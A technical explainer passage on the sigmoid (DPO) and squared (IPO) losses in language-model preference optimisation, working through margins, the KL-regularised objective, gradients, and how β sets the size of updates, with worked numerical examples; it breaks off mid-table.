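# Sigmoid and IPO losses in preference optimisation, and how beta sets the size of the update

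## Preference pairs, the reference model and the margin both losses use

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. Developers do this after training the model to predict text and, usually, fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a sigmoid loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss. Both losses depend on a single number per pair, the margin, and both contain a coefficient, β, meant to control how far the trained model moves from its starting point.

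### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation of both losses, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green."

Human annotators supplied the labels in much of the early work. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. Now the labels more often come from another language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes 245,898 pairs built this way. The developers collected responses from 24 models of very different sizes, had a large model score each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness,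 honesty and instruction following, and averaged the four scores. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The preference datasets in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open family, range from 150,000 to 260,000 pairs.

The label records only which response the judge scored higher, so the standard loss treats a pair scored 4.8 against 1.2 the same way as a pair scored 3.1 against 3.0. Lambert, in the online textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists this equal weighting among the weaknesses that later variants of DPO try to fix.

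### The policy, the reference model and log-probabilities

"Policy", a term from reinforcement learning, here means the language model being trained. The model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of their logarithms. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, its probability is 0.0125. The natural logarithms of the three token probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.30, which add up to −4.38, the natural logarithm of 0.0125.

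Longer responses have far lower total log-probabilities. A 40-token response has a total of about −40, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, even when each token has a probability of about 0.37. These totals are therefore informative only when compared with each other. Both losses in their original form use the sum over the whole response, as does *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Other recipes divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes the meaning of β considerably.

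Both losses compare the model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. Hugging Face's trainer makes this copy unless the user supplies another reference. Rafailov and colleagues used the fine-tuned model that had generated the dataset's responses when it was available. They had no such model for the dialogue data, so they first fine-tuned a general model on the chosen responses alone and used the result as both reference and starting point, to narrow the gap between the reference and the text in the pairs. Since the reference never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the dataset once, before training, and then remove it from memory.

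### From log-ratio to margin

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model:

log-ratio(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The margin, written Δ, is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. Take a pair with these values at some point during training:

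| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Probability relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | 7.4 times as high |
| Rejected | −47 | −44 | −3 | 0.05 times as high |

The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. Exponentiating 2 and −3 gives the ratio of each response's new probability to its earlier one. The chosen response is now e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected response is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 times as probable.

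The same four numbers can also be grouped by model. Under the reference model, the chosen response's log-probability was already higher than the rejected one's by −42 − (−44) = 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Under the policy, it is higher by −40 − (−47) = 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1. The difference is again 5, so training has multiplied the odds by e⁵ ≈ 148. Most code, including Lambert's, computes the margin in this order.

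At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero, even for a pair in which the reference strongly favours the rejected response. The margin measures change from this starting point, so a policy can have a positive margin on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

### The objective behind both methods

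Neither method began with the margin. Both derive from an objective that researchers had used for years in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the policy to score well. The policy should earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving too far from the reference:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

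E denotes the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over those same samples. This average is never negative, even though individual log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the policy and reference distributions are identical. The log-ratios of +2 and −3 in the example do not estimate the KL divergence, because those two responses come from a dataset rather than from the policy.

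Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves away from such text can get high scores for bad responses. Second, without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats β as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

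This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course built on the textbook, gives the proof step by step. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a probability distribution, q, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the optimal policy is the one that minimises the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when π = q.

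*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that the solution is unique and traces the same exponential form through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning. In Dymetman's account, researchers working on language models largely rediscovered the result.

In words, the best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, while the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The formula then gives:

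| β | Optimal probability of A | Optimal probability of B | Margin of A over B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 10 | 1.61 |

At β = 5 the policy stays close to the reference, and the better response gains only three percentage points. At β = 1 the policy still gives more probability to B, the response with the lower reward, because the reference does. At β = 0.1 the reference has almost no influence on the policy.

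In the margin column, the optimal policy's margin is the difference in reward divided by β, because Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other. This cancellation makes both methods practical, since computing Z(x) would require an infeasible sum over every response a language model might write. If Δ = 5 were the optimal margin for the pair in the running example, the chosen response's reward would be 0.5 units higher than the rejected response's at β = 0.1, and 5 units higher at β = 1.

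Two cautions apply to the table. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. The formula describes the optimal policy, but a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

### Rewards from comparisons

A preference dataset contains no rewards, only winners. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a reward and that the difference between two rewards determines how often one response beats the other:

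P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of winning the comparison. A reward advantage of 1 raises that probability to 0.73, an advantage of 2 to 0.88 and an advantage of 5 to 0.993. This fixes the reward scale that β needs.

The assumption fails if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of three rewards can reproduce those choices. A response that wins every comparison is also a problem, because σ reaches 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on this second case, which is common because most datasets contain only one judgement per pair.

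### Offline and online training

In their original form, both methods are offline, meaning that the pairs exist before training begins and the policy generates nothing while it learns. In online training, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the resulting pair is used for the next update. The margin has the same definition in both settings, but training measures it on different text. An offline pair may contain responses from other models that the policy would hardly ever generate, as most of the offline pairs for Apertus do.

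The choice between offline and online training has a large effect on results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the DPO loss and varied how often the response generator received the latest weights. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3%. Offline training raised it to 53.2% and fully online training to 83.1%. Less frequent updates also helped. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, refreshing the generator every 100 steps gave 58.9% accuracy, against 53.7% offline. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already reported a clear online advantage in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly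 explain it.

The Apertus developers used only online training for their 8-billion-parameter model, but at 70 billion parameters this led to short and brittle responses, so they trained that model offline first. In their online runs, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some configurations and replaced it along with the generator in others. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets all margins to zero, and β then restrains movement from the latest reference instead of from the original model.

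DPO appeared in May 2023 and IPO that October. They differ in that DPO converts each comparison into a difference of rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, while IPO works with the preference probability directly.

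## How the sigmoid loss turns a margin into an update

The sigmoid loss for a preference pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the margin. It follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the optimal policy given a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted that formula to express an unknown reward in terms of a policy.

### From reward to loss

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, gives:

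log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The reward is therefore β times the response's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, in which the term β · log Z(x) cancels:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = σ(βΔ*)

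Here Δ* is the margin of the optimal policy. The right-hand side contains only β and four log-probabilities that a training program can compute.

The last step is maximum likelihood estimation. The developer puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown π* and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so each pair contributes:

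loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Developers train separate reward models with the same loss, using the reward model's scores in place of β times the log-ratios. Lambert writes out the full algebra in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

At the start of training Δ is zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for every pair and every β. A model that gave each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the judge's choice would have the same loss. If the first logged loss is clearly different, the policy and the reference usually did not start out identical.

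### The implicit reward

The implicit reward is β · log-ratio. In the running example, with β = 0.1, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 give implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that the chosen response wins. Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns the implicit rewards alongside the loss under the name "rewards".

Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping β · log Z(x) does not restrict the rewards that the method can represent. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference gives every response some probability. Without the dropped term, implicit rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so a developer who sees 0.2 logged for a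 response to one prompt and 0.1 for a response to another cannot tell from those values which response is better.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute how much the derivation guarantees. They argue that it assumes that the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, which holds only if

log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) > −(r_chosen − r_rejected)/β

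In the earlier two-response example, the left-hand side is −1.39 and the rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is −2 and the condition holds. At β = 1 it is −1 and the condition fails, which is why the optimal policy still favoured the worse response.

Z(x) cancels whether or not this condition holds, so the formula for the loss is still correct. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that reinforcement learning with the same penalty would favour the worse response in such a case. Their condition is still useful because it identifies the pairs on which a policy can reach its optimal margin and still rank the two responses wrongly.

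### The gradient and its two factors

Training changes the policy through the gradient of the loss, which has two parts. One is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin. Writing the loss as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) and differentiating gives:

dL/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The other factor is the derivative of the margin with respect to the model's parameters, ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of this derivative and affect the update only through Δ. A training step therefore raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and dL/dΔ scales the pair's contribution to the update.

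The factor β is the same for every pair and works like a step size. The factor σ(−βΔ) differs from pair to pair. It equals 1 − σ(βΔ), the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong outcome, in which the rejected response wins. Pairs that the policy already orders confidently get a small weight, and pairs that it orders wrongly get a large one. At β = 0.1 the values are:

| Margin Δ | Loss | Weight σ(−βΔ) | Gradient dL/dΔ |
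|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 | 0.88 | −0.088 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | −0.050 |
| 5 (running example) | 0.474 | 0.38 | −0.038 |
| 13.9 | 0.223 | 0.20 | −0.020 |
| 29.4 | 0.051 | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.0007 |

A gradient of −0.05 means that raising the margin by 1 lowers the loss by about 0.05. In the running example, when the margin grows from 0 to 5, the pair's gradient shrinks to about three quarters of its initial size.

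The weight cannot exceed 1, so even a pair with a very negative margin gets at most twice the weight it had at the start of training. This bound comes from the logistic function and limits the influence of a mislabelled pair. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) compares the logistic loss with a version based on the normal distribution, in which the loss on badly misordered pairs grows with the square of the margin and the weight keeps increasing as the margin becomes more negative.

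The main text of the DPO paper and Lambert both give the correct signs for the gradient, but the paper's appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid. A gradient implemented by hand from the appendix would give the largest weights to the pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

### Saturation

As βΔ grows, the weight approaches zero and the pair contributes less and less to training. The gradient falls to a tenth of its starting size when σ(−βΔ) = 0.05, or βΔ = log 19 ≈ 2.94. This happens at a margin of about 29 when β = 0.1 and about 294 when β = 0.01. The gradient never reaches zero, so the loss keeps pushing the margin up.

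β therefore also changes how pairs compare with each other. Take one pair with a margin of −20 and another with a margin of +20. At β = 0.01 the first pulls 1.2 times as hard as the second, and at β = 0.1 it pulls 7.4 times as hard. At β = 0.5 the ratio is about 22,000, so the second pair has practically no influence. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same double effect, on the size of the gradient and on the weighting of examples, for a related loss that has no reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a large β makes training more sensitive to noisy labels. This fits the arithmetic, since a wrong label typically produces a pair with a negative margin, and a large β gives such pairs most of the weight.

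Yang and colleagues also cite saturation when they argue that training can stall while the policy still prefers the rejected response. If the reference strongly favours that response, the margin has to grow a long way before the policy prefers the chosen one, and the gradient weakens as the margin grows. The severity depends on the size of the reference's log-probability gap relative to 1/β. At β = 0.1, if the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one's, the gradient still has about 54% of its starting size when the policy gives the two responses equal probability. With a gap of 50, it has 1.3%. Gaps of that size can easily occur when the rejected response is much shorter.

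### The best margin for a pair

If judges always chose the same response, the loss would have no minimum at any finite margin, the problem that led to IPO. Real judges often disagree. Suppose that they prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that the dataset contains many such judgements. The average loss for the pair is then:

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)

Its derivative with respect to Δ is β · (σ(βΔ) − p), which is zero when σ(βΔ) = p. Solving for the margin gives:

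Δ = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

At this margin the upward pull from judgements in favour of A exactly balances the downward pull from judgements in favour of B.

| Probability p | Best margin, β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 139 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 294 | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 460 | 46.0 | 9.2 |

These margins are larger than they may look. If judges prefer one response with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds between the two responses by 4. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The policy then almost always chooses the response that judges only moderately prefer, unless the reference strongly favoured the other one.

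The average loss at the best margin does not depend on β. For p = 0.8 it is 0.50, so a training loss that settles around 0.5 may already be as low as the disagreement in the labels allows.

A developer with only one judgement per pair cannot estimate p directly, but can use label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this method, called conservative DPO, as a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss with the two responses swapped. The formula above applies with p = 1 − ε, so the best margin is 22 when ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. The paper's own method instead multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the sigmoid, so a pair on which judges are evenly split has no effect on the policy.

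A training run may end far from these optima. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on human preference data at many values of β and measured the margins on held-out pairs. The median margin was 49 at β = 0.01, 19 at β = 0.075 and 12 at β = 0.3, the last from a single run. If every run had reached its optimum, β times the median margin would have been roughly constant, but it rose from 0.5 to 3.6. The formula gives the margin the loss pushes a pair towards, and the length and speed of training determine how close the pair gets.

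### β as a temperature

A temperature is a number that divides scores before a formula turns them into probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest score. β divides the reward in the optimal policy, so it is a temperature there, and Rafailov and colleagues call it one in a comment in their code. In σ(βΔ), β multiplies the margin, so the temperature is 1/β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) accordingly calls β an inverse temperature.

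With a low β, σ(βΔ) rises slowly as the margin Δ grows, so the policy needs a large margin to fit a given preference probability and ends up far from the reference. With a high β, a small margin is enough. A margin of 5 corresponds to a preference probability of 62% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 1.

At the optimum, a larger β requires a smaller margin and keeps the policy closer to the reference. For example, a preference probability of 0.8 requires a margin of 13.9 at β = 0.1 but only 1.4 at β = 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reverses this, stating that a large β requires a large margin and makes the policy move aggressively, while a small β keeps it close to the reference. The mistake may arise because a larger β does increase each pair's gradient at the start of training.

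Kruzhilov also interprets β in terms of noise in the judgements. If judges compare rewards with a random error of scale s, so that P = σ((r_chosen − r_rejected)/s), and the KL penalty has weight λ, the derivation gives the same loss with β = λ/s. The standard version fixes s at 1, which makes β equal to the penalty weight, but the preference data determine only the ratio. A β of 0.1 is equally consistent with a penalty weight of 0.1 and fairly decisive judges (s = 1), or with a weight of 0.5 and judges whose errors are five times as large (s = 5).

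### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tested a baseline, called unlikelihood, that omits the factor σ(−βΔ). It raises log π(chosen) and lowers log π(rejected) directly, with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term. With α = 1, its gradient for any single pair points in the same direction as DPO's, but every pair has the same weight throughout training.

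They ran the baseline on a task where GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six possible pairs from each set, and used a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. They tried α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They left the baseline out of the comparisons on Reddit summarisation and dialogue because its responses were generally meaningless. The two summaries they print consist almost entirely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

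The likely cause is that log π(rejected) has no lower bound. Without saturation, training can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected response less probable, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's output. Researchers who train models to forget particular texts had the same problem. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes how preference-based methods in that field replaced an unbounded objective with saturating ones, including the DPO loss with a refusal as the chosen response.

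The experiment is weak evidence about the weight alone, since Rafailov and colleagues print only two samples and give no scores for the baseline on summarisation or dialogue. Kruzhilov's results suggest that removing the weight does not always ruin a run. Dividing the sigmoid loss by β, subtracting its value at Δ = 0 and letting β approach zero gives the loss −Δ/2, which has a constant weight of one half. Kruzhilov's run with this loss was less stable than any run with a positive β, but it was among the best at separating chosen from rejected responses on held-out pairs, a measure that would not detect repetitive text. Kruzhilov notes that with such a loss, only settings such as the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

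## How the squared IPO loss sets a target margin

The margin that minimises the sigmoid loss, logit(p)/β, grows without limit as p, the probability that judges prefer one response, approaches 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on this growth and proposed IPO to fix it. The IPO loss, (Δ − 1/(2β))², is smallest when the margin Δ equals 1/(2β), even if one response wins every comparison.

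### When one response always wins

Suppose every judge prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward must then be infinitely higher than B's, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero. A larger β doesn't change this, because infinity divided by any finite β is still infinity. The KL penalty therefore no longer keeps the policy close to the reference on this pair.

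Preference data are often unanimous, even though unanimous judges may be rare. If judges prefer A with probability 0.8 and the dataset has only one label for the pair, A's observed win rate is either 100% or 0%. Three independent labels all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time. A single label is wrong one time in five, and the DPO optimum then assigns zero probability to the response that most judges prefer.

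*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms this limit by treating DPO as a classifier that predicts which response wins. If the predictor is unrestricted, the loss is lowest when its output equals the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. The paper's bounds on how well DPO can approximate real preferences assume finite log-odds, so they exclude this case.

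Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that, for any β, every global minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite margin on every training pair. In their account, β can slow the approach to these minima but does not change them. The chosen responses need only keep some probability above zero, so some minima give almost all probability to responses that are not in the data.

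### One objective for both methods

To compare DPO with alternatives, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO):

maximise E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′. y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the fixed distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

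Choosing the logit function, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), gives DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of a preference probability is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which is the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The logit has no upper limit and rises steeply near 1, so raising a preference probability from 95% to 99% increases Ψ by about as much as raising one from 50% to 84%.

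IPO takes its name from the identity function it uses, Ψ(p) = p. The policy then maximises its win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, no response can have a reward large enough to make the penalty irrelevant. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly describes IPO as the original RLHF objective with a different reward.

The exponential solution from RLHF still applies, with the win rate in place of the reward:

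π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β) / Z

Here p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a response sampled from μ. Two such probabilities differ by at most 1, so the optimal margin between any two responses is at most 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1.

### From the objective to the squared loss

Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting removes Z, as it did for DPO:

Δ*(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)) / β

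There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them. To turn this root-finding problem into a training loss, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues square the difference between the two sides and average over pairs sampled from μ:

L(π) = E[(Δ(y, y′) − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/β)²]

The optimal policy has a loss of zero. It is provably the only minimum if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. Without that condition, the solution is not unique. For example, if μ never produces the third of three possible responses, the loss does not constrain that response's probability, and infinitely many policies reach the minimum. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar three-response case to show that a policy with the lowest possible IPO loss can have a performance of minus infinity on that paper's measure.

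A developer does not know the win rates, so the next step replaces them with recorded labels. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise. The loss becomes:

E[(Δ(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β)²]

The two losses agree only on average over all pairs, because the average label for a particular pair is p(y ≻ y′), not a difference between two win rates. Expanding both squares gives the same Δ² term, and the terms without Δ do not depend on the policy. It is therefore enough to show that the average of Δ times the label equals the average of Δ times the difference in win rates.

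Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that Δ = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). For a fixed y, the average label over all y′ is p(y ≻ μ). For a fixed y′, the average label over all y is 1 − p(y′ ≻ μ). This gives:

E[Δ · I] = E[ℓ(y) · p(y ≻ μ)] − E[ℓ(y′) · (1 − p(y′ ≻ μ))] = E[ℓ(y) · (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)]

The last equality merges two averages, which is valid only because y and y′ have the same distribution. Multiplying Δ by the difference in win rates gives the same expression if y and y′ are also independent. That calculation uses the fact that μ has a win rate of one half against itself.

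Each recorded comparison now supplies two terms. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the margin is Δ. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the margin is −Δ. Their average is:

½[(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The final constant doesn't affect training, and the rest is the IPO loss. So the target margin of 1/(2β) is the midpoint between 0 and 1/β. The conference version of the paper also multiplies the loss by β, which changes the gradient's size but not the target.

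### When chosen and rejected responses come from different models

Many datasets break the assumption that both responses come independently from one distribution. The offline Apertus pairs match the best response from a pool of models with the worst. Online training also breaks the assumption if the developer keeps the best and worst of several samples. Two independent samples from the current policy, without this selection, satisfy it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) analyses IPO with such samples and shows that its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is its own best response in a game with KL penalties.

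When the assumption fails, the target is still 1/(2β), but the minimum is no longer guaranteed to be the policy with the best balance of win rate and KL divergence. Suppose a strong model writes A or B and a weak model writes C, and judges always prefer A to B and both of them to C. If both responses in each pair are sampled independently and uniformly from all three, A, B and C have win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. At β = 0.1, A then ends up with a margin of 3.3 over B and 6.7 over C. If every pair instead compares a response from the strong model with one from the weak model, A and B both end up with a margin of 5 over C, so training does not favour A over B even though judges always prefer A.

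Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give a form of the loss in which the pair can come from a different distribution than the opponents used to define the win rate. A judge compares each response in the pair with a third response, y″, sampled from μ, and the target becomes (I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″))/β. Standard preference datasets contain no third response, so a developer would have to collect new judgements or have a model supply them.

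Even with correct sampling, the choice of μ affects the result. Suppose judges prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.95. A beats both alternatives, but if μ is uniform, B has the higher win rate, 0.62 against 0.57, because it beats C more often than A does. If μ produces A 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%, A has the higher win rate, 0.58 against 0.53.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO ranks such an overall winner first. They also prove that the ranking is safe under any sampling if preferences grow consistently stronger along the order, as they do whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. IPO does not need that model for its derivation, but without it the ranking can depend on which responses the developer happened to collect. (Their β is the inverse of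 the one here, so their target is β/2.)

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which amplifies the training signal on pairs with a small difference in quality and dampens it on pairs with a large one. In the derivation, differences in preference strength emerge because the same responses appear in many comparisons. If each response appears in only one pair, with one label, there is nothing to average, so a pair that would divide judges 51 to 49 has the same target as one on which they would all agree.

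### The gradient on either side of the target

The derivative of the IPO loss with respect to the margin is:

dL/dΔ = 2(Δ − 1/(2β))

Below the target it is negative, so a training step raises the margin. Above the target it is positive, so a step lowers the margin. At β = 0.1 the two losses compare as follows:

| Margin Δ | IPO loss | IPO gradient | Sigmoid gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 625 | −50 | −0.088 |
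| 0 | 25 | −10 | −0.050 |
| 5 (running example) | 0 | 0 | −0.038 |
| 13.9 | 79 | +17.8 | −0.020 |
| 29.4 | 595 | +48.8 | −0.005 |
| 50 | 2,025 | +90 | −0.0007 |

The two gradient columns have different scales, so only their signs and the changes within each column are informative. In the running example, the margin is on the IPO target, so the IPO gradient is zero, while the sigmoid loss still pushes the margin upwards. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) draws the same contrast between a gradient that fades at a set threshold and an objective that is minimised only by an infinite log-ratio.

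The IPO gradient keeps growing with distance from the target, while the sigmoid gradient has an upper limit. At a margin of −20, the IPO gradient is five times as large as at zero, so a few pairs with extreme margins can dominate an IPO update.

Expanding the square gives an IPO loss of Δ² − Δ/β, plus a constant. The −Δ/β term is a constant upward push on Δ, like that of Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline, and the Δ² term is a penalty that eventually balances it. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) splits the loss this way and shows that, if both responses come from the reference model, IPO penalises the variance of the log-ratio, which does not change when every log-ratio shifts by the same amount. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a similar objection, that IPO limits the change in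 the ratio between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference.

If several judges label the same pair and prefer one response with probability p, the average IPO loss is lowest at a margin of (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1 the best margins are:

| Probability p | IPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 29.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46.0 |
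| 1 | 5.0 | infinite |

When a pair has only one label, both losses treat an 80% preference the same as a 100% preference. IPO's target margin is then 5 when it should be 3, and if the label is wrong, the target is a margin of 5 in favour of the wrong response. IPO limits the damage from a misleading label but doesn't detect the error.

Fisch and colleagues make a different criticism of the fixed target. Suppose a dataset shows that A beats B and B beats C. At β = 0.1, each pair has a target of 5, and IPO reaches both targets exactly, which puts A 10 above C. Adding a third comparison, in which A beats C, gives more evidence for A but shrinks the distance to 6.7, because the new pair also has a target of 5 and the three targets cannot all be met.

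However, the larger distance, 10, is less trustworthy because it arises from a missing pair. For three responses sampled uniformly and judged in this order, the correct optimum of the identity objective is 6.7, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. IPO is thus sensitive to which pairs the dataset contains, which is a serious concern when most possible pairs are absent.

### The bandit experiments

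Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a short list of actions without a prompt. The smallest problem has two actions, a uniform reference policy and a judge who always prefers the first action. The first action's win rate against the uniform distribution is 3/4 and the second's is 1/4, so the IPO optimum gives the first action a probability of σ(1/(2β)), while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at every β.

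| β | First action, IPO | First action, DPO |
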